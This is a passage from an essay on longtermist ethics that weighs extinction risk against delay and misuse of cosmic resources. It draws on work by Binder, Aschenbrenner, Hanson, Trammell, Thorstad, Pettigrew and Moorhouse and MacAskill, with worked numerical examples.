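e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The first factor shrinks by a proportion *h* each year, while the second grows as the launch gets safer. Their product is largest when the second factor's yearly proportional growth has fallen to *h*. Until then, waiting another year raises the second factor by a larger proportion than it lowers the first.

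Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk is 0.1% a year, while the risk from a launch starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best launch date is about 22 years away, when the launch risk is just under 1%. Waiting until then raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 97%.

The person-affecting model with the same safety progress would have favored an immediate launch, since present people should stop waiting once the risk is below about 19%. The calculation for the long-run future has almost the same form, but it uses the yearly chance that civilization ends instead of the yearly chance that an individual dies. If civilization's yearly risk is much lower, anyone concerned with the long-run future should be far more patient than someone trying to live to see it.

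Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 60% to 40% could lead a developer to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

Faster economic growth might reduce danger even without a single decisive launch. As Bostrom describes it, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) portrays the present as a "time of perils," when humanity can build technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to spend much on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives while staying alive stays just as valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth can bring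 forward the time when they do so and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the meantime.

If the dangerous period lasted a century, with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, the total risk would be about 18%. If growth twice as fast halved the period but raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would fall to about 14%. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, it would rise to about 22%. Doubling the speed of growth therefore reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles. That is plausible for dangers that accumulate with time, such as the chance of a war between states that already have nuclear weapons. It is much less plausible for dangers that come with each new invention, because faster growth packs the same inventions into fewer years.

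Binder and Aschenbrenner both treat speed as a means to survival. Their arguments would give someone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 ranking a reason to hurry, but only where hurrying makes extinction less likely.

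## What extinction would cost

Extinction destroys whatever value the future would otherwise have had. If the best feasible future is worth 1, a civilization headed for it would lose 1 by dying out, while one headed for a future worth 0.1 would lose only 0.1. This doesn't affect Bostrom's comparison of extinction with delay, because delay removes a share of the same value. If survivors would achieve only a tenth of what they could, ten million years of delay and a percentage point of extinction risk would both reduce expected value by a tenth as much. The comparison with misuse does change, because the worse survivors would use their resources, the less value extinction destroys.

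### Who else might use the resources

In a Forethought supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell measure value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. That difference is smaller if someone else would otherwise have used the same galaxies.

The replacement could evolve on Earth. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, they would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve higher intelligence and build a civilization. MacAskill and Trammell think this is more likely than not. Human extinction would then amount to a delay in expansion. If a successor species took a hundred million years to appear, about 2% of the reachable galaxies would be lost, by Ord's figures. If it used the remaining galaxies as well as humans would have, nearly all the value would survive.

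Their estimate depends on how hard it is to get from clever animals to civilization. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use a model in which life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. They estimate that Earth will remain suitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion more years. That is plenty of time for civilization to evolve again from clever animals, unless that transition includes a hard step, in which case a second civilization on Earth would be very unlikely.

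Aliens might also take our place. MacAskill and Trammell put the chance that they would settle our region, if no intelligent life from Earth did so, at about even. They show the effect on Flourishing with a formula:

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2).

Here *f** is the value of a best feasible future and *f* is the expected value of the future, both calculated without accounting for aliens. If we went extinct, aliens would use a fraction *A* of the resources we would have used. The formula assumes that value is proportional to resources, that humans and aliens use resources equally well on average, and that they would evenly split any resources both could have obtained.

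If *f** is 1, *f* is 0.1 and *A* is 0.5, the expected value of the future falls from 0.1 to 0.075, and the expected value of the best feasible future falls from 1 to 0.975. F therefore falls from 10% to about 7.7%.

The formula seems to understate the effect. It subtracts the resources humanity takes from the aliens but not those the aliens take from humanity. If *A* were 1, aliens would use everything just as well without humanity, so humanity's existence would add nothing, yet the formula still gives *f*/2. Subtracting both amounts makes the loss from extinction *f*(1 − *A*), or 0.05 in the example. The best feasible future is then worth 0.725, and F is about 6.9%.

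The cost of extinction also depends on its cause. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the galaxies to whoever comes next. But if an AI without experiences killed everyone and spread worthless structures through space, it would displace aliens who might have used the resources well. In the example, taking half of the contested resources would destroy 0.025 of value, so this outcome would be worse than an empty Earth. MacAskill and Trammell therefore treat such a takeover as the zero point when they compare preventing it with improving Flourishing.

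### When aliens might arrive

Hanson and colleagues base their argument about aliens on how surprisingly early humanity seems to have appeared. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and the chance of completing every hard step needed for a civilization to evolve rises steeply with the time available. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most civilizations should therefore arise far in the future.

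Hanson and colleagues argue that if some civilizations expand fast and never stop, they will eventually fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have arrived before then. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In one version of their simulation, where civilizations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of meeting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. We would have little warning of a civilization expanding very fast, because its light would reach us only shortly before it did.

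Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. If the model is right, aliens will reach almost all of those galaxies before we could, whether or not humanity survives.

If humanity went extinct, the galaxies near Earth wouldn't stay empty forever either. Aliens would take about twice as long to reach an empty Earth as to meet our descendants, because two frontiers approaching each other at the same speed each cover half the remaining gap. In the half-light-speed version, extinction would leave nearby resources idle for very roughly 1 to 5 billion years.

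If there are alien rivals, delay matters more to anyone who wants humanity to control as much territory as possible. Without rivals, each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies. If rivals would meet us on every side in 500 million years, starting a year late would move the border inward by half a year's travel and shrink our volume by about one part in 330 million. One percentage point of survival probability would then be worth about 3 million years of delay, down from 50 million without rivals. This is still a strong case for putting safety before haste. If the aliens would use the galaxies as well as we would, no value would be lost when they took galaxies we could have reached.

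The evidence for Hanson and colleagues' model is thin. It assumes that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilization that goes on to expand, and they concede that the model is probably oversimplified. Much of the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early would disappear if planets around long-lived stars couldn't support advanced life.

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates *A* at 84% or more. If the other civilizations were as good as ours, at most 16% of *f* would then be lost if humanity went extinct. According to a companion post, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, people who treat their choices as evidence of what their exact copies elsewhere will choose may have reason to give significant weight to the idea that others would take nearly everything. If others would take everything, humanity adds value only by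 using resources better than they would.

In the blog post *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson reaches the milder conclusion that humanity still controls what its descendants experience before they meet aliens, perhaps for a billion years, and can influence the mixture of cultures afterward.

### Which worlds get saved

Preventing a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where it would otherwise have happened, and Trammell (2018) points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that those worlds may not be average. Suppose we don't know whether people can learn to live in lasting peace or will always return to war. An asteroid threatens peaceful and violent worlds equally, but nuclear war is more likely in violent ones, so preventing it disproportionately saves violent worlds. If violent worlds have terrible futures, the risk of war acts as a "fuse" that shuts them down before worse can happen.

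MacAskill and Trammell put numbers on the idea. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1%. The average is 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one, which averages 20%. If we then learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention, the probability that our world is badly run rises from 50% to

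(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ 0.20 = 95%.

Expected Flourishing in the rescued world is therefore

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Preventing extinction in this case is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested. An asteroid is no likelier to strike a badly run world than a well-run one, so deflecting it would still save a future worth 10% on average.

In the forum discussion of Trammell's post, one reader objected that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are little evidence of how violent people are. Trammell agreed that much of the work against nuclear war also prevents accidents, so it might not differ much from asteroid deflection. Another reader argued that a near-war shows how people behave now, and that behavior can change over the long run. The size of the adjustment therefore depends on how long the causes of a catastrophe would last after it was averted.

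The correlation can also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of uncertainty about how much the best possible algorithms could do with a given amount of computation. If they could do a great deal, AI may reach dangerous abilities quickly, which raises the risk of a takeover. But each unit of computation could also produce more value, so preventing a takeover would be most valuable in the worlds where the risk is highest. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument for lowering the estimate is stronger on balance, though they call this debatable.

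### Danger after the rescue

A narrow escape also suggests that further catastrophes are likely. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this problem in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as a century of human life if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

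Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly *v* in this model, whatever the risk is. At 20%, eliminating it has a one-in-five chance of preventing extinction, and surviving the century is worth five centuries of value, including the present one. At 2%, the chance is one in 50 and survival is worth 50 centuries. A higher risk makes extinction this century more likely but reduces the value of surviving by the same factor. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point, however, is worth 0.05*v* at 20% and 0.5*v* at 2%, so the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher.

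Even if civilization grows, reducing risk is worth far less when the risk is high. If civilization spread through space at a steady speed, its value per century might rise with the cube of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60*v* if the risk were 20% per century, but 75 million *v* if it were 0.2%, where *v* is the value of this century.

Thorstad finds the best reply in the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the danger is high now but will soon fall and stay low. He calculates the value of reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in multiples of *v*, for dangerous periods of different lengths:

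| Length of dangerous period | 1% risk per century afterward | 0.1% afterward | 0.01% afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

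He doubts that the danger will end soon enough. He argues that people who hope humanity will grow wiser give few details. Aschenbrenner's growth model treats consumption as the source of risk, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. Protective technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at the Earth. Settling other planets would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from those at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six from all sources. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach settlers on Mars.

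Critics answer that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. In the table's most favorable case, reducing the risk is worth 160*v*. Even a 1% chance of that case adds 1.6*v* to the expected value, sixteen times the 0.1*v* that the same reduction is worth if the danger never falls. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this kind of argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, as does the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low.

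Thorstad responds in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025) that a 1% probability needs evidence too. The versions of the hypothesis that produce enormous values combine several strong claims: that risk is 10–20% this century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everybody, and most such futures deserve a tiny probability. Chappell replies that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default.

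Much of this dispute is about the next couple of thousand years. Thorstad grants that very distant descendants might be safer once they are spread over many star systems, because a catastrophe could travel no faster than light. Humanity's chance of lasting 2,000 years to get that far is about 1% if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, and 82% if the risk is 1% per century. Chappell thinks nobody can be confident that interstellar settlement will take that long.

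If Thorstad is right, preventing extinction loses much of its advantage over helping people alive today. Its value falls less relative to preventing delay or misuse, because he expects the same uncertainty about how long humanity will last to lower the value of other efforts to improve the long-term future.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

All these estimates assume that the future has positive expected value. If that value were negative, extinction would be a gain on the scale. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that future people will probably value what we value or things we are neutral about, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. It gives less weight to the possibility that later generations could choose extinction if things went badly, because the worst futures would probably be controlled by indifferent or malicious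 agents, who would make worse choices than we would.

A rescue can be bad even when the average is positive. If the badly run world in the earlier example were worth −5%, the average would still be 7%, but a rescued world would be worth 0.95 × (−5%) + 0.05 × 19% = −3.8%. MacAskill and Trammell accept that, on some moral views, preventing a catastrophe could be bad for this reason.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, raises a different problem, which arises even when the expected value is positive. He asks what follows if longtermists, who give priority to the far future, are allowed to be averse to risk. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life and considers four possible futures:

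| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness for ten billion people | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery for ten billion people | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to an imaginary Happy Future Fund reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other outcomes in proportion. Its expected benefit is about a billion happy years. The expected harm of a donation to an imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a painless end to humanity, is about as large.

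Pettigrew then replaces expected value with the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. A cautious person might replace the probability *p* of doing at least a certain amount of good with *p*^1.5. A 50% chance then counts as about 0.35, so on a birdwatching trip this person would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as a guaranteed 35.

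Of the four futures, the happy one falls in weight from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30 million, while the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but now counts for only about a fifth as much. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so the cautious person should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew suggests that the conclusion might extend to people who aren't cautious themselves. He thinks the leader of eight climbers roped together should turn back if three of them would rather do so than risk serious injury, even if the other five would go on. He reasons that choices that could harm others should give extra weight to those who are more risk-averse, and that most people are risk-averse. He doesn't ask anyone to act on the argument, and he takes no position on whether it discredits the longtermists'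 values or their theory of choice.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to reject risk aversion in moral choices. Anyone who uses the scale from 0 to 1 already rejects it, since the scale requires the standard axioms of expected utility, which Buchak's theory relaxes. Another way is to hold that ending humanity would be wrong whatever the result of the calculation. Pettigrew considers one possible reason, an obligation to past generations who made sacrifices so that humanity would continue, but replies that they wanted it to continue in a good form, not in universal misery.

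Others might say that art and knowledge make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.5, the result reverses if they make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. With an exponent of 1.6, even making it eight times as good doesn't reverse the result.

Pettigrew's result holds for any probability of extinction, but it depends on both extreme futures being very unlikely. If the happy future had a probability of 1% and the miserable one 0.01%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But the same cautious person would now give the happy future a weight of 0.001 and the miserable one 0.00015, and would prefer to prevent extinction.

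Pettigrew also considers a case where both charities improve the odds of good futures relative to the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, a small improvement is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead. With an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation wins even when the happy future becomes 18 times as likely relative to the miserable one and the mediocre future becomes nine times as likely.

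## How a surviving civilization could misuse its resources

Extinction destroys little of value if the civilization would otherwise have wasted nearly all its resources. It is hard to judge whether it would have, because a civilization that wastes its resources could still look successful. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill start from a future that almost anyone would be glad to live in and ask what it could still be missing.

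In a scenario called common-sense utopia, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose freely among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Many people would call this at least a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and freedom are enough, because what matters is that people can live as they like. They reject it, partly because of history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practiced slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often not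 even the victims saw that this was wrong. People of almost every moral outlook can point to something comparable today. A cosmopolitan can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and anyone who cares about animals to the tens of billions living in misery on farms. Whichever of them is right, the modern world has achieved much less than its wealth allowed.

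History is weaker evidence about a common-sense utopia than about the present, because such a utopia by definition has no war or poverty and very little suffering. Any remaining errors would be ones that abundance and freedom don't correct.

### Leaving resources idle

A civilization can make one such error by staying small. On the linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would then achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This figure assumes that a best feasible future uses nearly all of them and that nobody else would put the rest to excellent use. Common-sense utopia is smaller still. If each star supports ten billion flesh-and-blood people, as Bostrom guesses, its population would need about ten stars out of 10²².

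Its members would have no reason to complain. Settling another galaxy wouldn't make anyone already alive better off, so few people would ask for it. People also have a poor feel for scale. In surveys, the amount they will pay for a charitable program often barely changes with the program's size. (That is a fact about how people judge, and it doesn't settle whether scale matters.)

On the total view, the idle galaxies are a nearly complete loss. They are no loss on an average view, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, because adding people at the same level would not change the average. They are also no loss on a person-affecting view, since nobody is deprived of anything. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, a permanently untouched universe is the best outcome available.

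A civilization that settles the galaxies can still misuse them. On the linear view, the fraction of galaxies it settles is multiplied by the fraction of the possible value it gets from each. If it settles half of them and gets a tenth of the possible value from each, it achieves 0.05 of the total possible value.

### The number and length of lives

Suppose a star system could support either a billion lives at a welfare level of 100 or a hundred billion lives at a level of 5. On the total view, the small population has a value of 100 billion and the large one 500 billion, so choosing the small one loses four fifths of the possible value.

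A critical-level view reverses this, because it holds that a life improves the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 10, the small population is worth 90 billion and the large one minus 500 billion, which is worse than leaving the system empty. The small population is also better on an average view, since its average welfare is 100, compared with 5 for the large one.

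The length of lives matters in a similar way. A civilization might run happy digital workers for an hour each and then shut them down. If value is just the sum of happy hours, it doesn't matter how many lives those hours are divided among. On a critical-level view, an hour of happiness falls far below the critical level, so a universe full of these workers could have negative value. A civilization could also make lives too long, by supporting a few people for millions of years each. If the second million years add less to a life than the first, the total view favors more lives, each shorter.

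Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, compares a world of excellent and very different lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the varied world's best-off person. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but nearly every standard theory of population ethics implies the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would help many people and harm nobody, so it would be an improvement. The improved world would have the same number of people at each welfare level as the world of copies, and the standard theories count such worlds as equally good. They therefore rank the world of copies above the original varied world.

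So on those theories, uniformity doesn't reduce the value of a universe of copies. On MacAskill's saturation view, each near-duplicate eventually adds less value than the one before, so such a universe could miss out on almost all the value it might have had. According to *The Reified Referent*, Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the added variety, and MacAskill replied that he had never claimed each person in the varied world is better off.

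### The treatment of digital minds

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings could copy themselves quickly, use less energy, survive in more places and travel between stars more easily than people can. Mistakes about how to treat them would therefore affect nearly everyone.

One possible mistake is to own digital minds, as people own software today. Common-sense utopia rules out most suffering among digital minds, but it leaves room for their lives to be far worse than they could have been. Suppose 999 beings in every thousand are digital, and each digital being gets a tenth of the wellbeing it could have had. On the total view, the civilization then achieves only about 10% of what was possible for its members, even if every human lives perfectly. There are further losses on other views. Owning a being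 with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its work. Death may also be bad in itself, and shutting down a digital mind may count as a death.

Someone who thinks digital minds have no experiences and no moral claims sees no loss in any of this. They would consider it wasteful to give machines resources that people could use.

Giving digital minds full rights carries a different risk. If they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and control most of society. That would be a catastrophe on what Moorhouse calls a "humanity forever" view (*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*), which holds that a great future must carry on recognizably human values. He contrasts it with the view that a great future would have to differ radically from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. People with either view want to avoid the obvious disasters, but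 they could still disagree profoundly about what should come next.

MacAskill expects society to give digital minds too few rights rather than too many. He thinks the companies that build digital minds will train them not to speak up for themselves, so that the companies can keep owning them. These companies might also bias AI advisers toward the convenient conclusion that digital minds are mere tools.

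### What makes a life go well

Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. According to hedonism, wellbeing depends only on the quality of a person's experiences. The objective list view adds goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. According to preference-satisfactionism, a person's life goes well when they get what they want.

The three rarely conflict in practice today, because money, health and education usually help on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to curves that pass through the same few points and then diverge wildly. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings would be working far beyond those points, and a future close to the best on one account could be nearly worthless on another:

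| Future | Hedonism | Objective list view | Preference-satisfactionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in constant bliss, without friendship, knowledge or growth | Close to the best | Most value lost | Good only if bliss is what they want |
| People who strive, learn, love and create | Most value lost, since the machines get more happiness from the same resources | Close to the best | Good if they get what they want |
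| Beings that get all they want but feel very little | Almost worthless | Most value lost | Close to the best |

A mixture of all three futures would be safer. But if only one of the accounts is right and the other two uses are worth little, a civilization that divided its resources equally would still lose about two thirds of the value on the linear view.

### The first division of the galaxies

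The first wave of settlement could permanently determine who owns almost everything. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever sends the fastest probes can keep what they reach. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources holds them indefinitely. Control could then end up with a very small group, selected for its willingness to grab resources, and most of today's moral diversity would disappear.

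If 20 billion galaxies were divided equally among eight billion people, each person would get about two and a half. Most people have no use for a galaxy. If they couldn't easily trade, and nine in ten owners left theirs idle, nine tenths of the value would be lost on the linear view. Dividing everything among people now alive would also leave out later generations and digital minds.

Someone who cares about fairness or diversity would see "seizers keepers" as a grave loss even if the winners used every star. A strict total utilitarian would not, as long as the winners used the stars well. Someone who believes that first possession gives rightful ownership might see no injustice in it. Some environmentalists would welcome setting most of the galaxies aside as wilderness, but anyone who prefers flourishing lives to barren rock would consider it a disaster.

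### Decision-makers who discount the future

Future decision-makers might also spend resources too early. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people in 2100 who give each later year 2% less weight than the one before, in a civilization that will last a million years. These people can make the coming year better by some amount, but doing so makes every year from 2250 onward worse by half that amount. Someone who weighs all years equally would be appalled, since the losses add up to about 500,000 times the gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that people who discount the future at 2% would accept the trade.

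With these exact numbers, discounters would narrowly reject the offer, because at 2% a year the discounted losses are about 1.2 times the gain. If the losses began in 2270, they would be about 0.8 times the gain, and the discounters would accept. A civilization that accepted many such offers would still choose well each time by its own standards, but it would end up with a tiny fraction of what a patient one could achieve.

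Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that running computers now instead of waiting for a colder universe could be a real example of misuse, although they note that the physics is in dispute. If Bennett and colleagues are right that this wait brings no benefit, the example fails. People who think the timing of a benefit doesn't matter morally would see a loss in discounting later benefits, while those who accept pure time preference would not, and might consider waiting the mistake. On a person-affecting view, whether early spending is a misuse depends on whom it harms. If it changes which people exist centuries later, those people can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off.

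### Other errors

*No Easy Eutopia* describes other possible flaws. A society might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy, and so give suffering far too little weight. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or disruptive, just as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Some people might choose short, natural lives while others live enormously long, enhanced ones, which would be a serious flaw if inequality is bad in itself.

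Future people might also make stranger mistakes. They might fail at acausal trade, in which civilizations that can never contact each other cooperate by working out what the other would do. They might live in a simulation and never seriously consider that possibility. They might mishandle infinite value. The first generation able to lock in society's values might do so before thinking them through, or values might drift until they are worthless. Fear of moral error could also make a society so meddling and paranoid that it stifles the openness it needs to improve.

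These entries aren't equally credible, and a reader who gives no weight to acausal trade can drop it without much effect on the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill include such recent ideas partly to suggest that later thinkers will discover more.

They also offer an explanation for why a near-best future seems so close. People tend to believe that one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find plenty left to improve. People who reached a utopia may find the same. But this is only weak evidence that a near-best future is further away than it seems, because people who have grown used to a wonderful world could be underrating it.

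### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as several factors multiplied together, to show how a single error could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Each factor measures how well a civilization does on one issue, from 0 to 1.

A civilization that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six issues would have an average score of 0.78, but the product of its scores would be only 0.021. Raising the five higher scores to 1 would increase the product to just 0.03, while raising the lowest to 0.9 would increase it to about 0.64.

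They then suppose that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average product halves with each factor added. With five factors it is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th scores 0.48.

They call that last figure the best feasible future, but they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, where the model's value is about 0.64. If 0.64 is rescaled to 1, the average future is worth about 0.05, and about one future in 160 is mostly great.

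The argument for multiplying moral goods together draws on two familiar cases. Someone who has good health, work and friends but suffers from severe depression has only one problem, yet their wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone for whom everything goes well. Wealth also seems to follow roughly the distribution that multiplying many causes would produce. The depression case is more relevant, because the distribution of wealth reflects how people come to have money and is little evidence of how moral goods combine.

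### How far the model can be trusted

The factors are unlikely to be independent, because a society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably also reason carefully about how to divide the galaxies. If all five factors always moved together, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if they were independent, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The real figures presumably lie between those two cases.

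MacAskill concludes from this that one ruler who makes every important decision might get all of them right, whereas many separate decision-makers will almost certainly get some wrong. In the model, the single ruler could do 28% worse on every factor and still match them on average. MacAskill calls the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralized power has a terrible record. The argument also conflicts with most of his recommendations.

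Assuming independence also leaves out the effect of people trying to get everything right. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares great futures to aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but planes are common because engineers try to build them. The one-in-160 figure therefore describes futures in which nobody seriously tries to bring about a great one.

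Whether one factor can make up for another matters even more. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, about 62% of futures would be mostly great, a hundred times as many. Some factors clearly multiply. On the total view, a civilization's value is the number of galaxies it uses times the average value it gets from each. The case for multiplying the others is much weaker. A civilization that never tries acausal trade misses some gains, but its people are no less happy. And if half the galaxies treat digital minds well and half treat them terribly, the result is an average of the two, so long as the terrible half isn't worse than nothing. The model fits best when a civilization makes the same mistake everywhere.

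The model also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Its low scores follow from the number of factors and the assumption that a civilization typically gets halfway on each. If every factor fell between 0.8 and 1, the product of five would average 0.59, and a typical future would be mostly great. The argument therefore depends on the list of errors, which gives reasons to think that some factors could fall near zero.

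But that list combines concerns from many moral views, and no single view includes all of them. A hedonist doesn't mind a universe without friendship, and someone with a person-affecting view doesn't mind a small one. Anyone using the model should count only the errors that would matter on one view at a time, which may leave far fewer than a dozen factors. The number of factors greatly affects the result. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the expected value of the future could be something like 10⁻²⁰ of the value of the best future. With the uniform factors above, 66 would be enough to make it that low.

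Its other objection is that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can't represent a future worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. That is correct, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the problem, because multiplying two of them would give a positive value, as if the future were good. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, but don't consider them negligible.

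### Whether a theorist can know the best future

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* disputes the assumption that a theorist can work out the best future. It criticizes MacAskill's saturation view, which scores futures by how much of an imagined map of possible experiences they fill, but its objection applies to any attempt to calculate the ideal. John Stuart Mill argued that people learn which lives are worth living by trying them, in "experiments in living". Karl Popper argued that we can't know in advance what we will discover later. If people find out what is worth wanting by living, arguing and changing their minds, a philosopher can't work it out for them beforehand. On this account, variety matters because it is how people discover value, whereas MacAskill treats it as valuable in itself.

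The objection applies more strongly to the saturation view than to *No Easy Eutopia*. MacAskill concedes that he designed the map to give the results he wanted. *No Easy Eutopia* doesn't say what the best future is, only that few of the likely ones come close to it. Still, its scale depends on how a well-informed judge would rank futures, and if people partly create what is valuable as they go, there may be no fixed ranking. The Cosmos essay accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it objects to calculating the answer rather than to comparing futures.

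MacAskill also thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to an ideal now, and writes that we should assume we have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he notes that since Plato's *Republic* one generation's utopia has tended to look dystopian to later generations. He proposes aiming for a waystation instead: a society with little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. We can aim for this without knowing the ideal, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will help. He prefers this to Popper's recommendation of solving the most urgent problems one by one, because he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to rank them.

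A reader in the discussion with Moorhouse asked why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss when they could steadily improve the society they have. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the ideal. Moorhouse answered that he hopes the two approaches lead to similar choices in practice, and said that concentrated power, for example, looks bad under both. MacAskill's calculation about the single ruler suggests that the approaches could lead to different conclusions about concentrated power.

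## How the comparison depends on whether value grows with resources

Suppose a civilization fills the Milky Way with good lives and leaves the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies alone. If each additional galaxy of good lives is worth as much as the first, the civilization has lost almost all the value it could have achieved, but if one galaxy already comes close to the most value possible, it has lost almost nothing. How value grows with resources also determines how much value is lost by delaying expansion and how much priority survival should have over other goals.

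### Linear views

If value grows in proportion to resources, delaying expansion by a year loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the achievable value, and leaving half the galaxies idle loses half of it. Misuse can lose nearly as much value as extinction, since a civilization might achieve only 5% of the best feasible value.

On linear views, a civilization must also use each galaxy very well to come close to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reason that if every parcel of resources adds its value independently, some arrangement of matter probably yields more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. They expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others, so even a universe full of free and happy people could fall well short of that future.

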